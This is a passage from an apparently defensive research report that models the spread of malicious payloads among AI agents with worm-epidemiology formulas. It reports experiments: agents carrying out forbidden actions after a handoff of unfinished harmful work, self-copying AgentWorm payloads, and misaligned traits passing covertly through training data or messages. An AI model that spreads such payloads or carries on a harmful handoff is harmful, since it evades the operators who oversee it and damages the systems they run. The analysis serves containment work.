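Later work has tested the written form more than the memories. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their warning on agents with a command line and files, and against payloads developed to defeat it. They do not report how it affected normal cooperation, which it could plausibly harm. Suppose a coordinating agent asks another agent to switch to a new test server and tell the rest of the team to do the same. This fits the warning's definition of a mind virus, because it asks the agent to do something and pass the request on. In one published exchange, a warned agent said it might have mistaken a genuine system test for an attack, and apologised in case it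 had.

Lowering q may still be worth some loss of cooperation, because it lets agents have more contacts. At 50% clean-up, k has to stay below 1/q, which allows about 1.5 contacts per cycle at q = 0.65 and 2.7 at q = 0.37. If the value of the team's work depends mainly on the number of exchanges, the protected agents produce more value unless each exchange becomes more than about 43% less useful. An operator could measure that loss by giving agents harmless but unusual requests and comparing how often they complete them with and without the defence.

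### Updating models and agents

Distributing a patch is much easier for agents that share a hosted language model than it was for computers after Code Red, when hundreds of thousands of owners each had to install an update. Moore and colleagues thought a central authority that could do this automatically would need a level of trust and coordination that did not exist. A company that hosts a language model already has this control. It can add a filter or replace the model on its own servers, and every agent that uses the service gets the change at its next request. In the race formula, the average wait for the patch falls to almost zero, so the size of the outbreak depends mainly on how long the provider takes to notice the problem and prepare a fix.

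Preparing a patch is harder for an AI model than it was for Code Red, because the model has no single flaw to fix. Training it to refuse a payload only makes compliance less likely, and may also make it refuse legitimate instructions that look similar.

Testing a fix is equally difficult, because an attacker can search through thousands of payloads and send only the best one. If 150 randomly chosen payloads all failed, a tester could reasonably conclude that at most about 2% of similar payloads would work, but a small share is enough for the attacker. Repeating the search after each model update would at least show whether the known method had started to work again.

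Containment can work despite some failures. If the best available payload infected 2% of the agents it reached, then with 50% clean-up, an outbreak would grow only if each infected agent made more than 50 contacts per cycle. An imperfect fix could therefore stop a payload from spreading among agents with few contacts, even though it could not guarantee any one agent's safety.

Updating the model does not change the agent's files, so the new model will still read a payload stored in an identity file. Some models may reject the payload, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but others may continue to follow it. Operators therefore need to clean the files as well.

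As in 2001, updates to self-hosted models depend on the owner. A developer cannot remotely update a downloaded copy of an open model such as Kimi K2.5, so its owner keeps the old version until they choose to replace it. Owners also have to install new versions of the agent framework themselves, so safer default settings may take a long time to reach existing agents. In the example with 50% clean-up, the outbreak would continue despite a fully effective update to hosted models if more than about 32% of agents ran on models that nobody had updated. At 5% clean-up, fewer than 2% would be enough.

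## Software monoculture and model diversity

A company that hosts a language model can use a single update to protect every agent that runs on it. Because those agents share a model, a single payload or faulty update can also affect them all at once. Security specialists began a long dispute in 2003 over how dangerous a software monoculture is, and many of their arguments also apply to agents.

### The case against uniform software

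In September 2003 Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other specialists published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk because most computers shared the flaws of one company's products. Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003) reported their argument that adding Apple, Linux and open-source software would protect computers, just as new strains of cotton had protected crops from the boll weevil.

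Geer restated the argument in a printed exchange with Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft, *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). He thought only two kinds of risk mattered to a whole nation. One is an attack on something unique and essential, such as an airport's approach radar. The owner can prevent this by spending enough on defence. The other is a cascade, in which each compromised computer attacks others. A cascade spreads most easily when all the computers are alike, so Geer saw diversity as the only answer.

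The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why common products get more infections. Attackers prefer popular targets, and an attempt to infect another machine is more likely to succeed if many machines run the same product. The second reason follows from the earlier formula for a randomly scanning worm, β = rN/2^32. If Code Red's 360,000 targets had been split evenly between two products with no common flaw, β would have fallen from about 3 to 1.5 per hour. The worm would have taken about twice as long to spread and could have infected only half the machines.

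The report recommended that governments use a wider mix of software and treat competition policy as part of security policy. It also recommended that they require Microsoft to publish the interfaces of Windows and Office, so that other companies' products could replace parts of them.

Geer left his job as chief technology officer of the security company @Stake within days. @Stake said it had not approved the report and did not share its views. A trade association whose members included competitors of Microsoft had sponsored the report, which gave critics a reason to question the motives behind it, though not its reasoning. The following year, Geer debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, who later wrote the quarantine proposal for the Internet. In that debate, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, Geer (2004) accepted that reducing the danger would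 be neither cheap nor easy.

### Cost, choice and trust

Aucsmith replied that organisations standardise because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain. Airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design fault grounding one type. A company with several operating systems may also have to write its own applications several times.

Bradner (2004) agreed that software monoculture was dangerous but doubted that anyone could do much about it. If an organisation used ten unrelated operating systems, one attack would threaten only about 10% of its machines, but he could think of hardly more than three realistic choices.

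In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) described three flaws in the argument he had signed. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, patches and firewalls, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, running two systems takes more skill than running one, and experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two. Third, two systems provide little diversity, and a network with both is open to attacks on either.

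A workshop held for the US Air Force in October 2007 examined that last point more closely. The Air Force planned to give its desktop computers almost identical software. Fred Schneider and Ken Birman, computer scientists at Cornell University, wrote the workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). It divides attacks into three classes, each of which has a rough counterpart among agents.

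| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniform software | Counterpart among agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Unsafe settings | Helps, because experts can prepare one safe set-up for everyone | An agent running without a sandbox |
| Technology | A flaw in the software | Hurts, because one attack works everywhere | A payload that a particular model tends to follow |
| Trust | Machines that trust one another | Helps, because a mixed group gives an attacker more ways in | Agents that act on their colleagues' messages |

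The workshop's speakers thought configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no data to confirm it. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform desktops, add automatic variation to the software, and reduce trust between its machines. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) likewise called a monoculture with automatic variation a sensible defence. Schneider and Lala (2009) wrote that such variation makes it hard for one piece of malware to cause widespread damage.

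Poor configuration also seems common among agents, since few OpenClaw owners appear to use the sandbox. For these owners, a single safe default would probably do more to limit spread than a wider choice of models.

### Variation within one product

Automatically varying each copy of a program offers some of the benefits of diversity without requiring different products. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley proposed this in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997). Many attacks depend on exactly where a program stores its data in memory. The Morris worm's overlong query, for example, had to overwrite a specific memory location. Forrest and colleagues added random amounts of unused space to a program's memory layout, so that an attack designed for one copy would miss its target in another.

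Address space randomization is a later form of the same idea, in which the operating system loads parts of a program at random positions. An attacker who guesses the position wrongly usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would add this to Windows Vista. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer felt vindicated.

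Shacham and colleagues had already shown the limits of the method in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004). The system they attacked had only 65,536 possible positions in memory. When a wrong guess crashed part of the web server, the server replaced that part with a new copy in the same position, so the attacker could keep guessing and broke in after 216 seconds on average.

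Code Red needed about 20 minutes to find each victim. An extra 216 seconds per victim would have slowed it by only about 15%, although the crashes might have alerted administrators. The same delay would have slowed Slammer much more, because its infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. Guessing is much harder on newer computers because they have far more possible positions.

Variation of this kind has other drawbacks. Schneider's report notes that such variation turns break-ins into crashes, which is a poor trade-off for a system that must stay available. Variation also complicates debugging. A column in Communications of the ACM raised similar doubts about its effects on development, performance and maintenance.

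Agents probably would not benefit much from the same method. A payload in plain English does not depend on positions in memory. If an operator gave the identity file a different name on every computer, an agent that followed an instruction to save text there would still use the right file. Varying the agents' personalities did not stop Papadopoulos and colleagues' action payloads either. The general reason, according to Schneider's report, is that random variation can disrupt an attack that relies on a program's internal details, but not one that misuses what an interface is designed to do. A malicious message to an agent is the second kind of attack, because agents are designed to read messages and act on them.

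### Diversity as a way to recover

Diversity can also help people recover from an outbreak that nobody stopped. *The Phoenix Recovery System* (Junqueira, Bhagwan and colleagues, 2003) proposes a system, Phoenix, in which users store backup copies on one another's machines to protect against a worm that erases the data on every computer it infects.

If the copies were on randomly chosen machines, a user would need more than 340,000 of them to be certain that one survived a worm as large as Code Red. Phoenix instead chooses machines that have no software in common with the original. It describes each computer by attributes such as its operating system, browser and web server, and looks for the smallest group in which, for every attribute, at least two machines differ. A worm that exploits a single product must therefore leave at least one copy intact.

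In a simulation of 1,000 computers with eight attributes each, the average backup group had only about two machines, including the original, even when most computers were much alike. But the few unusual machines were heavily loaded because so many others needed them. Using figures for actual browsers and operating systems, with one browser on 93% of machines, Junqueira and colleagues found that some users could back up data equal to only a fifth of the space they contributed.

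An operator can protect an agent's files more simply, by keeping clean copies in storage that no agent can change. But if the agents that inspect and repair infected agents run the same model, they may be infected by the payload in the files they inspect. A few agents on a different model could help here, for the same reason that Phoenix uses unusual machines.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects its customers' Windows computers. The computers crashed, and many could not restart. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

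The CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker, and no computer passed the fault to another, so throttling or segmentation would not have helped. A second security product would have helped, because an airline with CrowdStrike on half its check-in desks could have kept the other half open. Sending the update to a small group of machines first would have revealed the fault without the cost of running two products.

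The affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, so the monoculture responsible was much narrower than the one Geer had warned about. It consisted of large organisations that had chosen the same security product. Operators who count only the models their agents use could likewise overlook a framework, package marketplace or message filter that those agents share. A faulty update to a filter could cut off every agent behind it, even if those agents use ten different models.

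### How different are different models?

Models from different companies are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, they would have matched about a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

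Jiang and colleagues found similar convergence in open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

Both studies tested models that are now old, and similar answers do not prove that the same payloads work on different models. The agent experiments give more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues used the same fixed message templates on all five models, and the add-on package completed its cycle in 53% of trials on the most resistant model and 87–91% on the other four. Wu and colleagues' handoff tests used unfinished prohibited work written by a modified version of Qwen-27B. Agents running other models carried out the harmful action 5 to 45 percentage points more often, depending on the model, than when asked directly.

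A model's developer is a poor predictor of its resistance. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 resembled OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more than it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was immune. An operator who replaced half of a group of Haiku agents with GPT-5.4 would have gained little protection, despite using two suppliers.

Some kinds of influence may depend more on whether the models are related. In experiments on "subliminal learning", Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained one model on text or numbers written by another. The trained model picked up the other's preferences even though the data seemed unrelated to them, but usually only if both had started from the same base model. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite later work that uses the effect to spread dispositions between agents without either agent detecting it. If the same limit applies to messages between agents, a mixed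 population would have real protection against this kind of spread, but less against a payload in ordinary language, which any model can read.

Differences between frameworks create a clearer barrier. Zhang and colleagues had to redesign AgentWorm before it worked on Hermes Agent. A payload that spreads by accident, or whose author knows only one framework, might therefore fail to spread to another. But Hermes can install packages from the same marketplace as OpenClaw, and its tool for importing OpenClaw set-ups could spread the infection if it copied an infected file.

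### A population with two models

The containment model gives a rough idea of what mixing AI models can achieve. Suppose half the agents run MiniMax-M2.5 and half run Kimi-K2.5, the most and least compliant of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, with infection probabilities of 0.84 and 0.40 respectively. Each infected agent contacts five others at random per cycle, so on average 2.5 of them run each model.

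If the chance of infection depends only on the recipient's model, an infected agent running either model infects 2.5 × 0.84 = 2.1 MiniMax agents and 2.5 × 0.40 = 1.0 Kimi agents per cycle, or 3.1 in total. This is the average of 4.2 for an all-MiniMax population and 2.0 for an all-Kimi population.

If the payload cannot pass between the two models, each half has its own outbreak. An infected MiniMax agent causes 2.1 new infections and an infected Kimi agent causes 1.0. The larger value, 2.1, determines whether infection can persist.

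For cases between these extremes, let c be the chance that an infection passes from one model to the other, divided by what that chance would be if it depended only on the recipient. When c is 0.5, the next-generation matrix from the earlier section gives a reproduction number of about 2.5. The last column of the table shows the share of infected agents that operators would have to clean each cycle to end the outbreak.

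| Population | New infections per cycle | Clean-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| All MiniMax | 4.2 | 81% |
| Half and half, payload crosses freely (c = 1) | 3.1 | 76% |
| Half and half, payload crosses half as well (c = 0.5) | 2.5 | 71% |
| Half and half, payload never crosses (c = 0) | 2.1 | 68% |
| All Kimi | 2.0 | 67% |

Diversity slows an outbreak only to the extent that the payload crosses between models less easily than it spreads within one. If the payload crosses freely, replacing half of the MiniMax agents with Kimi helps only because Kimi is more resistant, and replacing all of them helps more. An outbreak can grow more slowly in a population that uses only a resistant model than in an even mix of two models, even if nothing passes between the two.

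However, the growth rate doesn't determine how many agents end up infected. With 50% clean-up and no crossing, infection settles at about 39% of the MiniMax half and dies out among the Kimi agents. That is 19% of the whole population, compared with 37% if every agent runs Kimi. If only about a third of the agents run MiniMax, again with no crossing, the growth value falls to 1.35, well below the all-Kimi value, but that advantage disappears if c is above roughly 0.5.

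#### Adding more models

Using more than two models helps if they are equally resistant and the payload crosses poorly. With n equally common models, an infected agent makes k/n contacts with agents that run its own model and the rest with others, so the number of new infections per cycle is

(kq/n) × [1 + (n − 1)c]

For k = 5 and q = 0.40, this gives:

| Number of models | Payload never crosses | Crosses half as well | Crosses freely |
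|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

At 50% clean-up, an outbreak dies out only if the value is below 1. If the payload spreads between different models half as well as between copies of the same model, ten models are not enough. No number of models would be, because the value never falls below ckq, which is 1.0 here. Schneier's objection that two systems are little better than one applies if the payload crosses easily between models. If it cannot cross at all, adding a second model lowers the value more than adding any later one.

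Nobody appears to have measured c. An experiment could pair infected and healthy agents in every combination of two models and compare the infection rates. For a fixed link or package, c is probably close to 1, since the recipient gets the same material whichever model the sender runs. It could be lower for messages that agents reword. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect an ideology to lose more of its content in a more varied population, though a payload that loses its content can remain just as infectious.

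All these figures assume that agents meet at random, but spread depends on the diversity among the agents that are in contact. A company may run one model throughout and let its agents talk mostly to one another. If that model is MiniMax, the growth value inside the company can approach 4.2, however varied the wider market is.

### Losing half or losing everything

The usual objection to choosing one resistant model is that the whole population fails together if someone finds a payload that defeats it. Kimi's figure of 0.40 comes from an attack not tailored to it. If a better payload raised that figure to 0.84, an all-Kimi population would be as vulnerable as an all-MiniMax one is now.

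Suppose each model has an independent 10% chance per year of an attack that takes over every agent running it, and that no attack spreads to agents running a different model.

| Population | Lose every agent | Lose exactly half | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resistant model | 10% | None | 10% |
| Two equally resistant models | 1% | 18% | 10% |
| One resistant model and one with a 30% chance | 3% | 34% | 20% |

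With two equally resistant models, the average loss stays the same, but a total loss becomes much less likely. Adding a weaker model also makes a total loss less likely, but doubles the average loss. The models make similar errors, so the same attack may tend to defeat both. If it does, the chance of a total loss rises back towards that of a single model.

Whether one model or two is better depends on how much harm losing some of the agents would do. A company whose agents answer separate customer enquiries could keep working with half of them, so it has good reason to use two strong models. If every agent in a team can reach the same passwords and files, one compromised agent may be enough to do the full damage. Using two models would raise that team's annual risk from 10% to 19%, which is the trust problem that the Air Force workshop identified. The team would do better to use the most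 resistant model available and restrict what each agent can reach.

A small reserve of agents running a different model may be a useful compromise. If 5% of an all-Kimi population switched to MiniMax, the growth value would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1, even if the payload spread freely between the two models. The reserve would help more if it also used a different framework and its model were at least as resistant as the main one. Operators could keep the reserve out of the main population's channels until they needed it for essential work or repairs.

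## Where the worm model does not fit agents

The formulas in the earlier sections come from worm research. They assume that a recognisable program arrives from an infected machine, that each contact has the same independent chance of success, and that nobody wants the program to spread. A randomly scanning worm satisfies these assumptions almost perfectly, but agents satisfy them only some of the time. Some mismatches change only a number in a formula, while others make a containment technique useless.

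### Harmful work without a worm-like payload

A worm carries its own instructions for copying, but agents can take up harmful behaviour from text that has no such instructions, such as the record of another agent's unfinished work. The handoff results mentioned earlier come from RogueHandoff-20, which Wu and colleagues built to measure how readily agents do this.

Each of the 20 scenarios is an administrative or technical task, such as releasing software or preserving legal records. The agent has four tools. Two only inspect the situation and reveal that a policy forbids a certain action. The third carries out that action, and the fourth completes the task safely.

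Wu and colleagues first gave the malicious request in every scenario to a version of Qwen-27B with weakened refusals. They kept its record up to its call to the harmful tool, before any result came back. They then tested each model under three conditions: with a legitimate task, with the malicious request, and with the unfinished record presented as the model's own recent history, followed by the message "Continue". A log that the agent could not alter recorded which actions it carried out.

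| Model | Harm on ordinary task | Harm after direct request | Harm after handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The direct request is a more informative comparison than the ordinary task, which has no harmful goal. In nine scenarios, DeepSeek did no harm when asked directly but caused harm after the handoff, and the reverse never happened. Qwen complied with nearly every direct request, so the handoff could add few new cases of harm.

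Each model was run only once per scenario and condition. The difference between handoff and direct request is clearly larger than chance only for DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, by Wu and colleagues' own test. Finding no harm in 20 ordinary tasks is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 14%. One model wrote all the histories, and how closely they resemble real failures is unknown. The experiment stopped at a single handoff, so no outbreak could occur.

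Wu and colleagues suggest four explanations for the handoff effect. The recipient may assume that someone has already approved the plan, or may just carry on with the next step. Accurate observations in the record may make the harmful action seem justified. A complete tool call may also influence the recipient more than the same idea in prose. To separate these explanations, they propose testing every combination of observations, plan and pending call. Removing pending calls would help most if the complete tool call is responsible, while restating the agent's permissions at each handoff would help most if the recipient assumes the plan was approved.

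Unwanted behaviour can also develop when no agent starts with a harmful record. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports that stereotyped answers could emerge while agents communicated, and that bias could spread to more than 80% of them. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found that communication magnified chance deviations into a marked demographic skew. An investigator who traced such a skew back might find no first infected agent and no malicious message.

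The epidemic model can still describe much of the spread that occurs among agents without a written payload. Its reproduction number requires only that one agent's output makes the same behaviour more likely in others. Defences that detect a payload, or a request to pass something on, are harder to adapt.

### Repeated attempts

The containment formulas treat each contact as an independent chance of infection. If that chance is q, n contacts infect a recipient with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 0.2, five contacts would give a 67% chance of infection.

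Zhang and colleagues' AgentWorm results can be used to check this assumption. An infected agent could approach the same target up to three times, and the extra attempts raised the success rate by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The last column of the table is a new calculation of the success rate that independent attempts would have produced. It accounts for the worm trying again only if the target has not stored the payload, and assumes that a stored payload is equally likely to complete the cycle after any attempt.

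| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | Expected if attempts are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 81% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 77% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated interaction can weaken a model's safeguards. But no model resisted less well than it would have if the attempts were independent, so the increase with repetition may only reflect the extra chances. Treating the attempts as independent is a reasonable approximation for the first three models.

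GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super were much more consistent, usually resisting a second attempt if they had resisted the first. Part of this may come from combining results across different routes and harmful actions. GLM-5 accepted most add-on packages but resisted most other attacks, so second attempts were mostly against difficult targets.

An agent that works with the same few colleagues every day may encounter the same payload many times. If each conversation is a new chance of infection, a payload that usually fails will eventually succeed. But if an agent that refuses once tends to keep refusing, a projection that counts every conversation as a new chance will overstate the spread.

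### When several agents have to agree

Those attempts all came from the same sender, but an agent might instead adopt a behaviour only after several different agents have done so. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) calls this complex contagion and argues that people often want confirmation from several others before they do something costly, risky or controversial. A worm is a simple contagion, because one successful contact is enough to infect a machine.

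The two kinds spread best through different networks. In one example, agents form a ring, each in contact with the two nearest agents on either side, and an agent adopts a behaviour once two of its contacts have. If agents 1 and 2 have adopted it, agent 3 does too, because it is in contact with both. Agent 4 then adopts it from agents 2 and 3, and the behaviour travels round the ring.

Replacing many of those local contacts with random ones elsewhere makes a simple contagion spread faster because it can jump to new parts of the ring. But a complex contagion may stop, since a distant agent is likely to hear from only one adopter.

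Suppose 1% of a large population has adopted a behaviour and an agent hears from five members chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is an adopter is about 5%, but the chance that at least two are is 0.1%. If hearing from two adopters is enough to persuade an agent, then in a team of six where everyone talks to everyone, two adopters will persuade the other four.

Segmentation would therefore have mixed effects on a behaviour that agents adopt only after confirmation from two others. A single link between two teams could carry a simple contagion, which needs only one source, but it could not provide the two sources this behaviour needs. Within each team, however, close contacts would help the behaviour take hold. Testing with one infected agent could also be misleading. If adoption always required two sources, the test would give a reproduction number of zero, even though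 two infected agents in the same team could start an outbreak.

There is little direct evidence of complex contagion among agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that continuous communication within a team can reinforce an idea. Their payloads spread better in the fully connected programming team, but possibly because the first infected agent could message everyone there. An experiment could send some agents the same message three times from one sender, and send others that message once from each of three senders. If the second group adopted the behaviour the message promotes more often, the number of sources would matter, not just the number of messages.

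One sender was often enough to pass on AgentWorm or the payloads in the chain experiment, so simple contagion is a reasonable model for them. Complex contagion is more plausible for a questionable strategy that looks more acceptable as other agents join in. The July 2026 attack might be an example, although the agents also had practical reasons to take part.

### Misbehaviour without contact

A computer cannot catch a worm that no other machine or person has sent it. An agent can begin to misbehave by itself. If a population makes M independent decisions, and decision number j has a probability pⱼ of starting a deviation, the chance of at least one start is

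P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_M)

If each of M decisions independently has probability p of starting a deviation, the probability of at least one start is 1 − (1 − p)^M. Suppose 40,000 agents each make 100 decisions a day, and one decision in a million starts a deviation. The population then averages four starts a day, with a 98% chance of at least one on any given day.

Copies of the same model may not fail independently, particularly if they receive the same input. Suppose a company adds an ambiguous instruction to the system prompt of 10,000 agents, and 10% of them interpret it as permission to skip a security check. About 1,000 agents will start skipping the check at nearly the same time, which could look like a very fast outbreak on a graph even if none of the agents can communicate.

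#### Telling contagion from a common cause

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when many people fall ill together, because the illness may have passed between them or come from the same contaminated water. Shalizi and Thomas (2011) analysed the equivalent problem for social behaviour in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Friends often behave alike because one influences the other, but they may also have become friends because they share a trait that causes the behaviour. If nobody has recorded that trait, researchers generally cannot use data on friendships and behaviour to distinguish the two explanations.

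Knowing which of two friends acted first doesn't show that one influenced the other, because the same trait may affect one sooner. Similarly, if an impossible task makes an agent more likely both to look for a message board and to cheat, the board's readers will cheat more than other agents even if its messages have no effect.

Operators can run the same agents again under different conditions, which sociologists can't do with people. They could repeat the tasks with communication switched off to measure how much misbehaviour occurs without contact. They could also send a particular message to randomly chosen groups of agents. Choosing whole groups is better than choosing individual agents, because an agent that wasn't sent the message could otherwise learn about it from one that was.

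Suppose 20 of 100 isolated agents misbehave, and 50 of 100 connected agents misbehave on the same tasks. Contact then accounts for about 30 of the 50 cases. Some of those 30 may also depend on traits the agents share. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* found that bias spread more easily among agents with shared stereotypes, whereas agents with conflicting stereotypes defended their own views more strongly. A shared disposition can therefore raise the infection probability as well as cause misbehaviour directly.

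When a new experiment is impossible, logs can help determine whether agents copied a behavior or invented it separately. If several agents use the same arbitrary file name or unusual sequence of steps, they probably did not each invent it. The logs should show which agents had read about it before using it. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping these logs in future experiments, while varying which agents can communicate and where the first deviation occurs.

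#### What quarantine can and cannot prevent

If a shared instruction causes agents to misbehave, isolating the ones that have misbehaved limits the harm they can do but leaves every other agent at the same risk. Resetting them does not help, because they receive the instruction again. If they misbehave again, an operator may mistake this for reinfection and keep looking for an infected agent that does not exist.

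If an agent with clean files misbehaves again while isolated, the likely explanation is a cause the agents share rather than spread between them. Withdrawing the shared instruction or returning to an earlier version of the model is then a better response than isolating agents.

Many incidents will involve both cases that start independently and cases that spread from other agents. At an R₀ of 0.5, each independent case leads to an average of two cases, including itself, so four independent cases a day produce eight in total. Even a quarantine that stopped all transmission would leave four. More generally, when R₀ is below 1, quarantine can prevent at most a fraction R₀ of cases, so it achieves little if most cases start independently.

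### Influence hidden in ordinary data

Content filters and human reviewers can act only on what they recognise in a message, and in subliminal learning, described earlier, the messages contain nothing for them to spot. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a GPT-4.1 "teacher" to prefer a certain animal or tree, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers.

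According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a summary of the published study, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code. A misaligned teacher passed on harmful tendencies even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Most of the traits tested were simple.

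Besides needing closely related models, the transfer may depend on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied smaller models that anyone can download in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. The transfer was usually strongest when this set was of moderate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters.

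The student's system prompt also had an effect. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Nief and colleagues could not examine the training service OpenAI offers for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how it works. Their explanation is therefore better established for small open models than for the model in the best-known result.

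#### Hidden influence in messages

These experiments changed the student by training it, which does not happen when agents only exchange messages. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden influence could also pass through conversation. They looked for three-digit numbers that made a model more likely to name a particular animal. For example, 613 increased its preference for lions. They told the first agent in a chain of six to favour such a number and share its enthusiasm, then asked each agent to name its favourite animal. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal.

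The influence weakened along the chain but sometimes reached the last agent. The most effective number for each animal made that agent name the animal 1.3 to 7.2 times as often as random numbers did, but the difference was statistically clear for only three of the ten animals. Averaged over the ten numbers chosen for each animal, the increase ranged from none to about twofold.

Weckbecker and colleagues also report an increase of up to 437 times at the last agent, but the baseline is a model that has had no conversation. In the most extreme cases, conversations about random numbers also raised the rate sharply, so the smaller figures better measure the effect of the chosen numbers.

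In a second experiment, the researchers looked for numbers that made agents more or less truthful. After conversations in a chain of three agents, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points between the best and worst numbers. The conversations themselves had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 78.7% to between about 70% and 75%, whichever kind of number the agents discussed. The preprint's subtitle refers to "viral misalignment", but the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, *Thought Virus*, refers to "spreading subliminal biases", which describes the results better.

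This route currently seems to be a minor threat in ordinary messages. The links between numbers and animals are specific to each model, so a number chosen for one model may have no such effect on another. The number also has to appear openly in the messages, so a reviewer could notice that several agents keep praising it, even without knowing what it does. Provenance labels would still help too, because they record where text came from regardless of its meaning.

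Training could be a more serious route. If a company trained its next model on records written by infected agents, the new model might acquire their tendencies even if operators had cleaned every context and persistent file. Quarantining the original agents after that would not remove the tendencies from the new model.

### Spread that operators want

A network administrator can treat almost any self-copying program as hostile without finding out what it does. But agents are connected so that they can adopt each other's findings, methods and plans. A correct bug fix may spread in the same way as a harmful shortcut, and a warning about an attack in the same way as the attack itself.

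Controls that ignore content, such as throttles, affect both harmful and useful messages, which is one reason for the harm to cooperation discussed earlier. To block only the harmful ones, a defence has to judge what messages contain.

It may be easier to judge the resulting action. Wu and colleagues argue that a previous agent's work can supply facts and plans but cannot grant permission. The recipient should check each consequential action against its current task, who it is working for and the limits that person has set. Knowing who sent a plan is not enough, because a trusted agent may have adopted a harmful one.

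In RogueHandoff-20, a separate program could have checked the policy and blocked the forbidden action without judging how persuasive the record was. But such a program needs a clear rule, and many tasks do not have one. It also would not stop an agent from passing the harmful plan to another agent whose actions nobody checks.

Blocking a worm's copies was enough to contain it, but agents also need some messages to spread intact. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that summaries can keep the subject of a restriction but weaken its force. For example, an instruction not to contact customers before a lawyer approves might become a note that legal review is under way. The next agent could then contact them without having received any harmful message.

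#### The case for keeping the worm model

However, agents may eventually face payloads that behave more like worms. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare the payloads in their search that copied themselves exactly to quines, programs that print their own source code. If payloads outside the laboratory were under similar selection pressure, the most successful ones might also keep the same wording, and methods designed for worms would then work better against them.

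That selection was partly artificial, because the researchers gave higher scores to ideological payloads that kept their original message. In longer chains, though, the researchers found some evidence that payloads adapted as agents changed them, without the search program.

Exact copying also matters less when a behaviour seems useful to the agents that adopt it, as it did in the July 2026 attack. If harmful strategies spread for that reason, selection would favour the ones that help agents with their tasks, however the agents word them.
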